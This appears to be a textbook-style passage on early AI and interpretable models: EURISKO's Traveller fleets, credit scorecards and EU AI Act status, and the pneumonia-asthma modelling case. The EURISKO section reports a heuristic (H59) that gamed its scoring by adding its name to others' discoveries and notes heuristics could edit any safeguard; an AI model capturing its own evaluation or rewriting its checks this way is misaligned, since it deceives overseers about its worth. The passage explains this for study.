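- IsA: the classes it belongs to, such as offensive weapons.
- Worth: 100, on a scale from 0 to 1,000. This is how useful energy guns are on a ship. It started at 500 and fell because ships that carried them kept losing simulated battles.
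- MyWorth: 400. This is how useful the record itself has been to the program. It also started at 500 and fell after the program spent time on analogies with other weapons that led nowhere.
- MyCreator: the person or the heuristic that created the unit, in this case Lenat.

Heuristics were also units, with slots for their conditions, actions and worth. A heuristic that could modify a weapon's record could therefore modify another heuristic too.

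The program first chose a topic, such as games or number theory. Each topic had an agenda, a list of tasks ranked by the strength of the reasons for doing them. Lenat describes one sequence in which the program worked on a heuristic called H12:

1. One heuristic says that an operation with many successes is worth generalising. H12 has such a record, so the program puts the task of generalising H12 on an agenda.
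2. When the task reaches the top, the program checks whether the reasons for it still hold. If its rating drops below that of the next task, it goes back into the list. Otherwise work begins.
3. The program collects the heuristics that might help. One of them finds that H12's quick test for relevance joins several conditions with AND. It creates a new version, H12′, that joins them with OR.
4. The program tries H12′ and keeps records. The new version passes the quick test much more often, but it passes the slower, full test no more often than H12 did.
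5. The program deletes H12′ and writes several heuristics that would have prevented it. One forbids replacing AND with OR in a condition, another forbids generalising the quick test, and another forbids changing the main connective in any slot.

Most of these prohibitions were too sweeping, so the program gave each only some chance of being followed and recorded the results. It eventually kept the first and a variant of the second.

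### The Traveller fleets

In the Trillion Credit Squadron tournament for the science-fiction game Traveller, players fought each other with fleets of spaceships. Each player had a trillion credits to spend on a fleet, and more than 100 pages of rules set out the costs and the trade-offs between armour, speed, fuel and weapons. The tactics were mostly trivial, so fleet design decided most battles.

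Lenat typed in 146 units that described the game. He also supplied a sensible-looking fleet of 20 large ships, each fairly fast and moderately armoured, with one enormous gun. The game's designers had arrived at a similar fleet using a mathematical model, and most players brought fleets of this type.

EURISKO altered the fleet, simulated a battle between two versions and listed the differences between the winner and the loser. It then wrote several candidate rules, each of which would have favoured the winner, and checked them against earlier battles. If more than one rule passed, it designed new fleets that followed one and broke the others. The alterations were random at first, but the program increasingly used the rules it had derived to guide them.

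No program could have tried every design. With about 50 parameters per ship and ten values for each, a single ship has roughly 10^50 possible designs. By 1982 EURISKO had used 1,300 hours of computing on the game. Each battle took at least two minutes, so EURISKO could have simulated at most 39,000 battles in that time.

EURISKO's 1981 fleet had 96 ships, just under the limit of 100. Most were slow and heavily armoured, and they carried many small missile weapons instead of one big gun. An enormous gun could destroy any of them with one shot, but only one ship per shot. In a typical battle, the opponent's 20 or so ships sank about 15 of EURISKO's in the first exchange of fire and lost about five. EURISKO led by 70 ships to 11 after the second exchange and by 46 to 1 after the fourth, and the fifth ended the battle.

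Chance produced some of the oddest ships. In one simulated battle, the only survivor on the losing side was a lifeboat so small and agile that the other fleet could not hit it. The program derived a rule to include one such ship in every fleet, and another rule then searched for a ship that could destroy the lifeboat. The result was a slow, unarmoured vessel with the largest possible guidance computer and a weapon that most players ignored because it could not damage heavy armour. This vessel could hit a lifeboat but was almost useless in ordinary combat.

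The program also exploited the way the rules calculated crew losses. A hit on the crew reduced their number to the next lower power of ten, so 370 people became 100. EURISKO designed ships that needed 99 people and gave them 101, so the 100 left after the first hit were still enough.

Nobody connected with the program had played the game or seen it played before the 1981 tournament, and Lenat told the journalist George Johnson three years later that he had never played it by hand. The fleet won all six rounds. The second opponent did some calculations and resigned before firing a shot, and later ones gave up after one or two exchanges. In the final, the opponent surrendered after Lenat pointed out that if his side was losing, it could leave only the unhittable ship at the front, repair all the others and start again.

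The organisers then changed the rules, for example by banning repairs, which made the unhittable ship nearly worthless. EURISKO kept some of its general heuristics, including one that favoured nearly extreme designs over fully extreme ones, and produced a fleet of mostly very fast ships with no armour. It won again in 1982.

The wins show that the fleets were good, but they don't show that only a program could have found them. The 1981 runner-up also used slow, heavily armoured ships with few large weapons, although his design was less extreme. Lenat describes the program's findings as loopholes in the game's rules, with little relevance to real naval design.

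Lenat also took part in the search. After about every 12 hours of computing, he deleted heuristics that he considered wrong and rewarded those he liked, which comes to about 100 rounds of selection over 1,300 hours. He gave himself about 60 per cent of the credit and the program 40 per cent, and thought that neither could have won alone. By his account, the program produced all the innovative designs and identified most of them as important, while he identified the rest and removed errors that would have wasted a great deal of time. The percentages are his impression. To measure his share, he would have had to run the program without his selection and enter the resulting fleet.

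### The heuristic that credited itself

One of the first heuristics that EURISKO created, H59, quickly reached a worth of nearly 999. Lenat was excited, but at first he could not see what it did so well. After watching it closely, he found that whenever the program made a conjecture with a high worth, H59 added its own name to the list of discoverers.

The program rated heuristics partly by the discoveries recorded under their names. The list of names was supposed to show which heuristics had produced a discovery, but any heuristic could write in it. Suppose ten heuristics make two good conjectures each, and H59 adds its name to all of them. Each of the ten is credited with two successes, and H59 with 20. The program kept heuristics with a high worth, so a rule that only added its name survived just as well as one that made discoveries. Selection could favour this trick without any intention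 to deceive and without anyone foreseeing it.

Lenat found this type of fault hard to prevent because the heuristics could change any of the program's code, including any safeguard he added. He finally put a small part of the code where the rest of the program could not modify it. *Beyond Fixed Representations* (2026) calls such heuristics parasitic because they captured the criterion that scored them. The same weakness matters for language-model agents that study how they are scored.

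Other surprises had the same origin. In another experiment, EURISKO created a heuristic for deleting all machine-made heuristics on the grounds that they were terrible. The program happened to delete this heuristic among the first. When EURISKO worked on LISP functions, it learned to overwrite basic data that LISP depended on, which destroyed its own working environment.

EURISKO's access to its own code also led to a useful discovery. LISP has a fast test for whether two things are the same object and a more general test for whether they are equal. A heuristic suggested running the fast test first, inside the general one. Lenat did not expect this to help, but the change made the general test faster and exposed a small bug in that version of LISP, which its programmers then fixed.

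### Why AM and EURISKO worked

Ritchie and Hanna (1984) argued that artificial intelligence researchers built large, impressive programs without always stating clearly what theory the programs contained, and used AM, Lenat's first program, as an example. AM performed impressively, but its techniques were obscure, so other researchers had little to build on. Lenat conceded some of the details, including that he had often written several of the published heuristics as one block of code. AM therefore had about 150 rules instead of 243, and some were very large, which made it harder to tell how much each heuristic contributed.

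*Why AM and Eurisko Appear to Work* (Lenat and Brown, 1984) traces much of AM's success to the form in which it stored concepts, an argument Lenat had also made the year before. Many useful mathematical concepts have very short definitions in LISP, a language with close ties to mathematics. A small change to one of these definitions therefore often produced another useful concept, even though AM was only editing program text.

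Lenat's early attempts to find new heuristics support this explanation. At first, each heuristic consisted of two blocks of LISP, one for its conditions and one for its actions, and many blocks were over a page long. Small changes to them almost always produced useless rules. Over six years, his group split the blocks into dozens of more specific slots, and the average piece of code shrank from 60 lines to three. The same kinds of small change then began to produce valuable heuristics.

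People also supplied the standard of what was interesting. Lenat wrote AM's initial criteria for judging concepts, and people could recognise prime numbers in its output because they already knew about them. The concepts AM began with also gave it a head start, because they included the bag, a collection that can contain the same item more than once. A bag is a natural way to represent the numbers in a sum, so Lenat attached little significance to AM's later discovery of arithmetic.

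This explanation is plausible, but it came after the results. Tom Dietterich, a machine-learning researcher at Oregon State University, called AM a methodological failure because nobody had run follow-up studies to find out what caused its successes. A study could have replaced the heuristics with random choices and counted how many useful concepts remained. *Beyond Fixed Representations* recommends this kind of test, called ablation, in which researchers remove part of a system and measure what it loses. Haase (1987), in *Discovery Systems*, observed that AM had seemed to bring superintelligent machines close, but no generation of automated mathematicians had followed.

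### The recovered source code

For decades nobody could check these accounts against EURISKO's code, because Lenat did not publish it and later said he had kept no copy. In November 2023, a programmer searched online for file names from Lenat's thesis. White_Flame recounts in *Doug Lenat's source code for AM and EURISKO* that the search led to an archive of Stanford's old computer files, which held AM, EURISKO and material on Traveller. A password had protected the files until Lenat's death earlier that year.

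Another programmer soon ran EURISKO, with almost no changes to the code, on modern software that reproduces the old LISP system. seveno4's public copy, *EURISKO*, includes instructions for running the program but no results. *eurisko lives*, a post on a Traveller forum, reports that the people working on the code promised to release the Traveller part later. The recovery shows that the program existed and still runs, but it does not yet confirm the story of the fleets or of H59. A new run would also lack Lenat's morning selections unless someone reconstructed them.

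### What limited the search

EURISKO clearly shows that a program doesn't have to be a learned network to surprise its builder. It learned from simulated battles, but it stored what it learned as readable rules and ratings. Searching a large space was enough to produce fleets that Lenat had not foreseen, just as a chess program's search can find a move its programmers would have missed. Lenat could then work out the cause by reading the rule or watching it run.

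The search still depended on a reliable way to test results. A computer could simulate a Traveller battle in minutes, and the rulebook defined what counted as winning. In circuit design, where EURISKO also did well, about one in 500 plausible candidates were interesting. Lenat thought automated search would have been hopeless at the time if the rate had been one in a billion.

EURISKO was less productive in mathematics. It started with about 200 mathematical concepts, evaluated another 1,000 in some 500 hours and rated 200 of them interesting. Eleven of these were valuable new heuristics, but none was a powerful heuristic specific to set theory or number theory. Lenat suspected that mathematicians had already found most of what was easy to find, or that he had organised the material too rigidly.

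The program's ability to improve itself was also limited. Lenat had made its control procedure editable so that the program could improve it, but every such change introduced bugs. A simulator also limits what a program can discover, because the simulator contains only what people put into it. Lenat gave the example of a simulator built on Newton's physics, from which a program might recover Newton's laws but never Einstein's.

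## Credit scoring: business rules and regression on application data

Lenders wrote down their specialists' rules about three decades before Stanford built MYCIN. During the Second World War, many credit analysts at American finance houses and mail-order firms left for military service. Lyn Thomas writes in *A Survey of Credit and Behavioural Scoring* (2000) that the firms had these analysts write down their rules of thumb so that less experienced staff could decide who got a loan. He counts the lists among the first expert systems, although clerks rather than computers applied them.

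Statisticians were meanwhile trying to derive the same judgements from records of past loans. In 1941 David Durand published a study of about 7,200 instalment loans, comparing those that were repaid with those that went bad. Bill Fair and Earl Isaac founded a company in 1956 that sold scoring systems built on this idea, and its FICO score later became the best-known credit score in the United States. Thomas credits the country's equal-credit laws of the mid-1970s with making lenders fully accept scoring, since a statistical score was easier to defend against a charge of discrimination than a manager's opinion. By 2007, when the Federal Reserve published its *Report to the Congress on Credit Scoring*, scoring was central to lending decisions.

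### From approval rules to points

A lender that works with fixed rules might use these:

- IF the applicant has been in the current job for less than a year, THEN refuse.
- IF the applicant has paid a bill late in the past two years, THEN refuse.
- IF the applicant uses more than 75 per cent of the limit on existing credit cards, THEN refuse.
- OTHERWISE approve.

This is the simplest form of rules-based analytics, and businesses use it widely, for example to hold back suspicious orders or sort invoices. Anyone can read the rules and predict their results. But a strength in one area can't make up for a weakness in another, so an applicant with a perfect payment record and eleven months in a well-paid job gets the same refusal as someone who fails all three tests. Fixed limits are also easy to avoid once people know them. If a bank flags transfers above €10,000, a customer can send two of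 €6,000 instead.

A scorecard replaces the separate tests with points that add up. People still choose the questions, but data on past borrowers determine the points. Naeem Siddiqi's SAS handbook, *Intelligent Credit Scoring*, recommends between 8 and 15 variables. Statisticians usually prefer fewer, but Siddiqi wants the scorecard to resemble the broad profile a good credit officer would put together. Lenders often keep a few fixed rules alongside the scorecard, such as a minimum legal age.

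### One scorecard, worked through

The score is a rescaled version of the odds that a borrower will repay:

score = offset + factor × ln(odds)

Odds of 50 to 1 mean that the lender expects 50 good borrowers for each bad one. A common convention, which the software documentation in Datrics' *Scorecard* also uses, sets 600 points at odds of 50 to 1 and lets every 20 extra points double the odds. These two choices fix the other numbers:

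factor = 20 / ln 2 ≈ 28.85

offset = 600 − 28.85 × ln 50 ≈ 487

At odds of 100 to 1, the formula gives 487 + 28.85 × 4.605, or about 620. At 580 points the odds are 25 to 1, so roughly 4 borrowers in 100 will default. The scale adds no accuracy. According to the documentation of *scale_double_odds*, a function in another scoring package, the purpose of scaling is to make scores easier to read.

The odds come from logistic regression. In the formula for p given earlier, the weighted sum z equals ln(p / (1 − p)), the logarithm of the odds. Since z is a sum with one term per feature, the score is also a sum.

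To find the terms, the developer usually divides each question into bands and calculates the weight of evidence for each band:

weight of evidence = ln(share of good borrowers in the band / share of bad borrowers in the band)

Suppose 60 per cent of good borrowers and 30 per cent of bad ones had no late payments. The weight of evidence for "no late payments" is then ln 2, or 0.69. If the regression gives this question a weight of 1, the answer is worth 28.85 × 0.69 = 20 points, which corresponds to a doubling of the odds. The regression often gives a weight below 1 because another question already covers some of the same information.

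An invented scorecard with three questions could look like this:

| Question | Points for each answer |
|---|---|
| Starting points, for everyone | 500 |
| Time in current job | under 1 year: 0; 1 to 5 years: 20; over 5 years: 35 |
| Late payments in the past two years | none: 60; one: 25; two or more: 0 |
| Share of card limit in use | under 30%: 45; 30 to 75%: 20; over 75%: 0 |

An applicant with three years in the job, no late payments and half the card limit in use gets 500 + 20 + 60 + 20 = 600 points. A second applicant with the same time in the job, one late payment and 90 per cent of the limit in use gets 500 + 20 + 25 + 0 = 545 points, or odds of about 7 to 1. If the lender requires at least 580 points, it approves the first applicant and refuses the second.

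In the United States a lender that refuses credit must be able to give the main reasons, and the scorecard makes them easy to find. The second applicant lost 45 points on card use, 35 on late payments and 15 on time in the job compared with the best possible answers, so the lender would name card use first. Comparing the applicant with the average one could change the order. If average applicants get 15 points for card use and 55 for late payments, the shortfalls are 15 and 30, and late payments come first. The main reason therefore depends on which comparison the lender chooses, even though the score is a simple sum.

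This scorecard has only 27 possible combinations of answers, so its builder could check them all. A scorecard with 12 questions of five answers each would have about 244 million. The builder would still know a great deal about every combination, because each answer adds the same number of points regardless of the other answers. XCON's rules lacked this property, which is why a new rule could disable an old one. Because a scorecard outputs a single number, nearly all its surprises are errors, which show up in borrowers' later behavior.

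### How the number can mislead

A feature can act as a proxy if it partly stands in for something the lender may not use, such as race. The Federal Reserve tested for this with the credit records of 301,536 people, which its staff linked to demographic data from the Social Security Administration. The staff built their own scoring model and re-estimated it on members of a single racial group. A feature that had predicted default only because it indicated race would have lost its weight in that sample. The scores hardly changed, so the staff concluded that no feature was a proxy for race to any substantive degree. Average scores still differed considerably between racial groups. The result covers only scores calculated from credit records, so a lender that asks for a postcode or an occupation would have to run its own test.

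The staff got a different result for age. When they estimated the model within a single age group, scores rose for older people and fell for younger people because of one feature, the length of the credit history. Dropping it would have made the predictions worse, because it was also informative about risk. The same feature lowered the scores of recent immigrants, whose American credit histories were short, like those of young people, but who repaid better than their scores predicted. The age correction would have lowered immigrants' scores further. Nobody at the credit bureaus had written a rule against immigrants, and the effect was found only when someone compared scores with repayments group by group.

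Economic conditions and lending practices also change after the data have been collected. In *The Failure of Models that Predict Failure* (2015), Rajan, Seru and Vig fitted a default model to American subprime mortgages from years in which lenders kept most of their loans, then applied it to later years in which lenders sold most of them to investors. The model predicted too few defaults, especially for borrowers with little information on record. Investors set prices mainly by credit scores and a few other recorded figures, so lenders had less reason to find out anything else, such as whether a job was secure. This use of credit scores changed who got a loan, so two borrowers with a score of 620 in different years did not carry the same risk, even though the scoring formula was unchanged.

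Third, a lender learns only whether the people it approved repaid. Suppose a bank used to refuse everyone with less than a year in their current job, except a few whom a branch manager knew personally. Those few probably repaid well, so a regression on the bank's records might assign no added risk to a new job. Developers try to correct for this by estimating how refused applicants would have behaved (reject inference), but they can't check the estimates against the records. A cleaner solution is to approve a small random sample of applicants below the score limit and accept the losses. A related gap in hospital records mattered in a comparison of methods for predicting deaths from pneumonia.

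### Dawes on simple sums and expert judgement

The alternative to a flawed formula is often human judgment, which tends to do worse. Robyn Dawes argued this in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (1979). He called a linear model proper if it uses the weights that best fit the data, as regression does, and improper if its weights are chosen in some cruder way. The crudest is to put all the features on the same scale, decide for each whether more is better or worse, and add them up with equal weights.

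Dawes collected several studies in which human judges and linear models used the same information. The figures below are correlations between prediction and outcome, where 0 means no relation and 1 means a perfect one.

| What they predicted | Human judges | Random weights with the right signs | Equal weights | Regression, tested on new cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grades of psychology graduate students at Illinois | 0.33 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
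| Later faculty ratings of graduate students at Oregon | 0.19 | 0.39 | 0.48 | 0.38 |
| Whether patients were psychotic or neurotic | 0.28 | 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.46 |

Even random weights did better than the average judge, as long as their signs were right. Equal weights beat regression in both student studies, which had only about 100 students each. With so few cases, a regression partly fits chance patterns in the sample. Regression did better than equal weights in the study of patients, which had 861 cases. A bank with hundreds of thousands of past loans also has many cases, so it has good reason to estimate its weights from them.

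Dawes saw a role for experts, who had chosen the features and knew whether each one raised or lowered the prediction. But they were bad at combining the features consistently. A scorecard similarly relies on people to choose the features and a formula to combine them. So does the regression on exclusive-or, where a person had to think of including the product of the inputs. An expert can still do better than a formula when the form leaves out something important, such as news that the applicant's employer is about to close.

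### Do complex models predict better?

A sum of points cannot represent interactions between variables unless someone includes them explicitly. For example, high card use may be a much worse sign in a person who has just lost a job. Boosted trees find such interactions automatically. The procedure builds a small decision tree, fits a second to the errors of the first, and continues for hundreds of rounds. Neural networks can also find interactions, in their hidden layers.

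Tree-based models have usually outperformed deep networks on credit data. Gunnarsson and colleagues, in *Deep Learning for Credit Scoring: Do or Don't?* (2021), compared two kinds of deep network with logistic regression, a single decision tree, random forests and XGBoost, a widely used program for boosted trees. XGBoost performed best. The deep networks did no better than networks with one hidden layer and took much more computing. *Why Do Tree-Based Models Still Outperform Deep Learning on Tabular Data?* (Grinsztajn, Oyallon and Varoquaux, 2022) found a similar pattern on 45 data sets from many fields. Part of the reason is that trees are little affected by useless columns and can fit sudden jumps, such as a risk that changes sharply at a certain income.

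A more complex model may predict defaults only slightly better than logistic regression. Fuster and colleagues, in *Predictably Unequal?* (2022), predicted defaults on more than nine million American mortgages. They measured accuracy by the AUC, the probability that a model ranks a randomly chosen defaulter as riskier than a randomly chosen borrower who repaid. Random guessing scores 0.5. Logistic regression scored about 0.85 and a random forest, which averages many decision trees, about 0.86. Even a small gain can be worth having, since a lender that lowers its default rate from 3.0 to 2.9 per cent on a million loans avoids 1,000 defaults. But Black and Hispanic borrowers were less likely to benefit from the change of model.

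For some outcomes, more complex models can hardly improve on a simple regression. In the Fragile Families Challenge, which Salganik and colleagues reported in 2020, 160 teams had almost 13,000 variables on some 4,200 families, covering the child's birth to age nine. They used these to predict six outcomes at age fifteen, including school grades and whether the family had been evicted. The organisers' benchmark was a regression with four variables: the mother's race, education and marital status at the birth, and an earlier measurement of the outcome or something close to it.

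The best entries were only slightly better than this benchmark. On a scale where 0 is no better than always predicting the average and 1 is perfect, they scored about 0.2 for grades and material hardship, and about 0.05 for the other four outcomes. The entries' predictions were also closer to each other than to the true outcomes, which suggests that most teams had found whatever predictive information the data contained. Some of the same researchers later interviewed 40 of the families and concluded that people should expect outcomes like these to be hard to predict, even with large data sets and complex algorithms.

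Katsikopoulos and Canellas argue in *Decoding human behavior with big data?* that simple rules of thumb can beat complex algorithms at predicting elections or deciding on bail. They selected examples rather than attempting a comprehensive review, so the article shows that this happens but not how often. They exclude images and speech from the argument.

Deep networks have since outperformed older methods on tables, at least smaller ones. *Accurate Predictions on Small Data with a Tabular Foundation Model* (Hollmann et al., January 2025) presented the second version of TabPFN, a network trained once on about 130 million artificial tables. A user gives it a table of past cases along with the new ones, and it predicts the missing outcomes in a single pass without changing its weights. On tables with up to 10,000 rows, it did better in 2.8 seconds than a combination of the strongest older methods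 did after four hours of tuning.

With both tuned, TabPFN scored 0.952 and the boosted-tree program CatBoost scored 0.822 on a scale that sets the worst method on each data set at 0 and the best at 1. The gap of 0.13 is therefore not a difference in AUC. If all the methods had AUCs between 0.84 and 0.86, it would amount to less than 0.003 in AUC.

*TabArena* (Erickson and colleagues, 2025), a regularly updated benchmark of 51 data sets, found more mixed results. Boosted trees were still strong, other deep networks had caught up given enough computing time, and pretrained models such as TabPFN excelled on small tables. In November 2025 Prior Labs released TabPFN-2.5 for tables of up to 50,000 rows. The company reported that it beat XGBoost on every small and medium classification task, but the comparison used XGBoost's default settings, which make it a weak baseline. Early in 2026 the team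 behind TabICLv2, an open competitor, reported that their model, without any tuning, outperformed a tuned version of TabPFN-2.5.

A lender with only a few thousand past loans, such as one launching a new product, therefore has the most to gain from these networks. A large lender can expect a small improvement over a well-made scorecard, and can get much of it from boosted trees. TabArena also draws its test cases from the same population as the training cases, so it does not measure what happens when the economy changes, which is when scorecard failures have been most expensive.

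Customers may not notice which method a lender uses. *Cubic Ridge Regression for Scaling Machine Learning Credit Risk Scores* (2025) describes how to fit machine-learning scores to the range and odds of an existing score. A score of 600 then looks the same as before, but nobody can break it down into a fixed number of points per answer.

### Where EU law draws the line

Whether a scorecard counts as artificial intelligence matters legally in the European Union. The AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, defines an AI system partly by its ability to infer from its input how to generate outputs. The *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (February 2025) explain how the European Commission interprets this definition. They are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the definition means.

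| Kind of system | The Commission's reading |
|---|---|
| Software that sorts or filters data by fixed rules written by people | Outside the definition |
| Expert system that draws conclusions from encoded knowledge | Inside |
| Program that always predicts the past average | Outside |
| Chess program with a conventional search and a hand-written evaluation | Outside |
| Model trained on labelled examples, such as a spam filter | Inside |
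| Linear or logistic regression | Disputed |

This boundary does not depend on whether a system can surprise its builders. A medical expert system like MYCIN falls inside it, even though it selects from lists that its builders wrote, but a chess program that finds moves its programmers missed falls outside. The approval rules at the start of this section would also fall outside.

The dispute over regression comes from one awkward sentence in the Commission's guidelines, which excludes systems that improve or speed up "well established optimisation methods, such as linear or logistic regression methods". Bertuzzi (2025), in *AI developers, users see guidelines on EU's definition of AI system*, reported that the Commission had excluded systems based on logistic regression. The Irish Council for Civil Liberties disagrees, arguing in *AI system definition guidelines fail to provide clarity* that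 regression stays within the Act when organisations use it to make decisions about people.

The second reading fits the context better. The Commission's examples in that passage are weather simulations and the allocation of satellite bandwidth, where a learned model makes a calculation faster. A scorecard learns from labelled cases to predict what a person will do, much as the spam filter learns from labelled e-mails. However, the guidelines treat long-established use as a sign that a system only does basic data processing, and few methods have been in use longer than the scorecard. A cautious lender would assume that the Act applies.

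If it does, most consumer scorecards are high-risk systems, which must meet requirements including documentation, accuracy and human oversight. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) give the example of a system that turns payment behaviour and income into a number for decisions on consumer credit or mortgages. Such a system is high-risk even if an employee approves each decision. Systems intended for detecting fraud, or for assessing companies only, are not high-risk under this heading. The draft only classifies systems that already count as AI, so it does not settle whether regression does. The Commission held a consultation on the draft until 23 July 2026.

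An amendment that entered into force on 27 July 2026 postponed the high-risk duties, and Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) gives 2 December 2027 as the new date for creditworthiness systems. Systems already in use by then come under the duties only if their design changes significantly afterwards, so a lender could keep using an old scorecard for years without having to meet them.

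Data-protection law already applies, whatever the scoring method. Dziennik.pl's *Bank oceni klienta dzięki AI. Algorytm sprawdzi Twoje dochody i historię płatności*, a Polish guide to the rules, describes the Court of Justice's ruling on SCHUFA, a German credit bureau. The court held that calculating a score can itself be an automated decision about a person if the lender relies on it decisively. Where the law permits such a decision, the applicant may have the right to request human review and contest the result.

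## Pneumonia risk: rules, regression and a neural network on the same patients

In the mid-1990s, researchers in Pittsburgh gave the same pneumonia records to a rule learner, a logistic regression, a neural network and several other methods. They wanted to find patients who could safely take antibiotics at home, which costs far less than a hospital stay and is safer for people at low risk. The network was among the most accurate models, but a rule learned by a different program led the researchers to decide against using the network on patients.

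### Eight methods on 14,199 patients

Cooper, Aliferis and colleagues (1997), in *An evaluation of machine-learning methods for predicting pneumonia mortality*, used the records of 14,199 adults from 78 American hospitals. About 11 per cent of them died. Medical specialists chose 46 of more than 250 variables, including age, asthma, blood pressure and findings on the chest X-ray, just as people choose the variables for a credit scorecard. The researchers built the models from 9,847 cases and tested them on the other 4,352.

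Five of the eight methods worked as follows:

| Method | How it predicts | Size |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | Weighted sum | 20 variables and 9 products of variables |
| Rule learner | Weighted vote of if-then rules | 90 to 427 rules |
| Neural network | One hidden layer | 8 hidden units, about 600 weights |
| Nearest neighbours | Share of deaths among the 400 most similar past patients | All 9,847 training cases |
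| Simple Bayes | Combines the findings as if they were independent | 136 probabilities |

The other three were a tree of regressions and two methods that first work out which variables depend on each other.

The rule learner derived its rules from the data, whereas specialists supplied MYCIN's. One rule predicted survival for patients under 23 whose blood oxygen was above a certain level. Each rule had a certainty factor, as in MYCIN, but the program calculated it from the training cases. Bruce Buchanan, who had helped devise MYCIN's certainty factors, was on the team.

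The network had only one hidden layer, so it was not deep. It had about 600 weights, while current networks can have billions. The rule sets were comparable in size, with between 192 and 1,040 conditions each.

The researchers compared the models by taking the patients each one rated safest, in groups ranging from 10 to 60 per cent of the test set, and counting how many had died. At each size, the models' error rates were within one percentage point of each other. For the safest 30 per cent, about 1,300 patients, all the error rates were below 1.5 per cent.

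When rates are this low, a difference of less than one percentage point can still matter. The researchers repeated the test for the network and nearest neighbours on new random splits of the records. Among the 30 per cent of patients rated safest, an average of 0.9 per cent died when the network did the rating and 1.5 per cent when nearest neighbours did, or about 12 deaths against 20. Most of the other differences were too small to confirm with this test set. The researchers estimated that they would need at least 27,000 cases to show that any of the other models differed from logistic regression.

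### The second data set

Later accounts often give the network a much bigger lead. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) reports an AUC of 0.86 for the network and 0.77 for logistic regression. Given 100 pairs of patients, each with one who did badly and one who did well, the network would rank 86 pairs correctly and the regression 77.

These two figures come from a different data set than the 14,199 patients, although retellings often merge the two. On the 14,199, the network's AUC was only about 0.02 higher. Caruana and colleagues do not name the other data set, but their references suggest it is the one analysed in *Predicting dire outcomes of patients with community acquired pneumonia* (Cooper, Abraham and colleagues, 2005). It covered 2,287 patients in Pittsburgh, Boston and Halifax, some of whom had stayed at home. The models had only 1,601 training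 cases and had to predict severe complications and certain admissions to intensive care as well as deaths.

The best model in the 2005 study was a neural network with extra outputs. A patient's length of stay in hospital is unknown at admission, so it cannot be an input, but the network can learn to predict it during training, alongside the main outcome. A long stay suggests serious illness even in a patient who recovered, so length of stay carries more information about risk than a plain yes or no. Both predictions use the same hidden layer, so training favours features that reflect how ill the patient is. A rule or a single regression has no hidden layer to share.

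### The asthma rule

The project's rule learner produced the rule that a history of asthma lowers a patient's risk of dying from pneumonia. Rich Caruana, who had trained the neural network as a graduate student, describes this in *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care* (2017). When the team asked its doctors, they said that asthma is a serious danger in pneumonia but that the pattern was probably real. People with asthma notice breathing problems sooner and get to a doctor faster, and hospitals often send them straight to intensive care. This treatment worked so well that they died less often than other patients.

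The explanation is plausible, but it is the doctors' judgement. Neither of Caruana's accounts reports how many asthmatic patients went to intensive care.

Some invented figures show how the rule could cause harm. Suppose 15 per cent of asthmatic patients would die with ordinary care and 5 per cent with intensive care, while 11 per cent of other patients die. If every asthmatic patient gets intensive care, the recorded death rate will be 5 per cent for asthmatic patients and 11 per cent for the others, so an accurate model will associate asthma with lower risk. If a hospital then uses the model to send asthmatic patients home, they lose the treatment that kept their death rate low.

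Cooper and colleagues had stated the general problem in 1997. Their records covered only hospital patients, so they had to assume that anyone with a very low risk of dying in hospital would also have a very low risk at home. Testing this by sending randomly chosen patients home would have been unethical. They had not foreseen that the assumption would fail for patients with asthma. Banks have the same kind of gap in their records for the applicants they refuse.

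The rule is also correct for some purposes. As Caruana points out, an insurer forecasting deaths under existing care should keep it. The rule becomes dangerous when a hospital uses it to decide who needs that care.

### How to repair each model

The team could delete the rule from the rule learner. The logistic regression had learned the same pattern as a negative weight on asthma, which the team could change to zero or a positive number. The network had no single weight to change, because its hidden units combined asthma with dozens of other inputs.

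Caruana and colleagues list three ways to retrain the network, each with a drawback:

- Leave out the asthmatic patients. The network then has no examples of the people it most needs to get right.
- Remove the asthma variable. Related variables, such as wheezing, may then take over part of the pattern.
- Record every asthmatic patient as a death. This treats intensive care and death as the same outcome.

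*Training Machine Learning Models by Regularizing their Explanations* (2018) also proposes training a network to make correct predictions and give good reasons for them at the same time. Training could penalise the network for treating asthma as a sign of low risk, but only if somebody already knew that asthma was a problem.

The team was more worried about patterns that nobody had noticed. Pregnant women with pneumonia, for example, might also get especially intensive treatment, and the network might have learned that pregnancy lowers the risk. The team could not check for this by reading the rules, because the more accurate network might have found patterns that the rule learner had missed. They therefore chose logistic regression for use with patients.

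Nobody showed that the network had learned the asthma pattern. Caruana and colleagues write that it "certainly" had, because the rule learner had. In *Interactive Machine Learning via Transparent Modeling* (2017), Caruana says only that it "probably did, too". The inference is reasonable, since the regression had also learned the pattern. The team could easily have checked it by running the test patients through the network twice, once with asthma marked "yes" for everyone and once with "no", and comparing the predicted risks. This kind of check works for any pattern that someone thinks of testing.

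### Generalised additive models

In 2015 Caruana and colleagues returned to the 14,199 patients with a kind of model that people can read in full. A generalised additive model replaces each weight in a regression with a curve:

ln(odds of death) = b + f1(x1) + f2(x2) + … + fn(xn)

Each function f shows how one variable raises or lowers the risk. A credit scorecard is a simple version of this kind of model, in which each function is a set of steps and the developer chooses where the steps fall. In the pneumonia model, the program learned the shape of each function from data by fitting many small decision trees to one variable at a time.

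The curve for age is flat at about −0.27 up to 50 and reaches +0.35 at 86. The difference is 0.62, and e^0.62 is about 1.9. If no other term involves age, an 86-year-old's odds of dying are therefore almost twice those of a 45-year-old with otherwise identical findings.

A sum of separate curves, one for each variable, cannot represent exclusive-or, for the same reason that a regression on x1 and x2 cannot. Caruana and colleagues therefore added functions of two variables, which they could display as coloured maps. The program selected 10 of the 1,035 possible pairs. One of the maps shows that cancer raises the risk most in the youngest patients.

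| Model | AUC on the 14,199 patients |
|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.843 |
| Random forest | 0.846 |
| Boosted trees | 0.849 |
| Additive model | 0.854 |
| Additive model with pairs | 0.857 |

The logistic regression used bands drawn up by specialists, such as ages 76 to 79. When Caruana and colleagues gave the additive model with pairs the same bands, its AUC fell by about 0.01, so most of its lead over the regression came from the learned curves. According to Caruana, the new model was as accurate as the best of the old networks.

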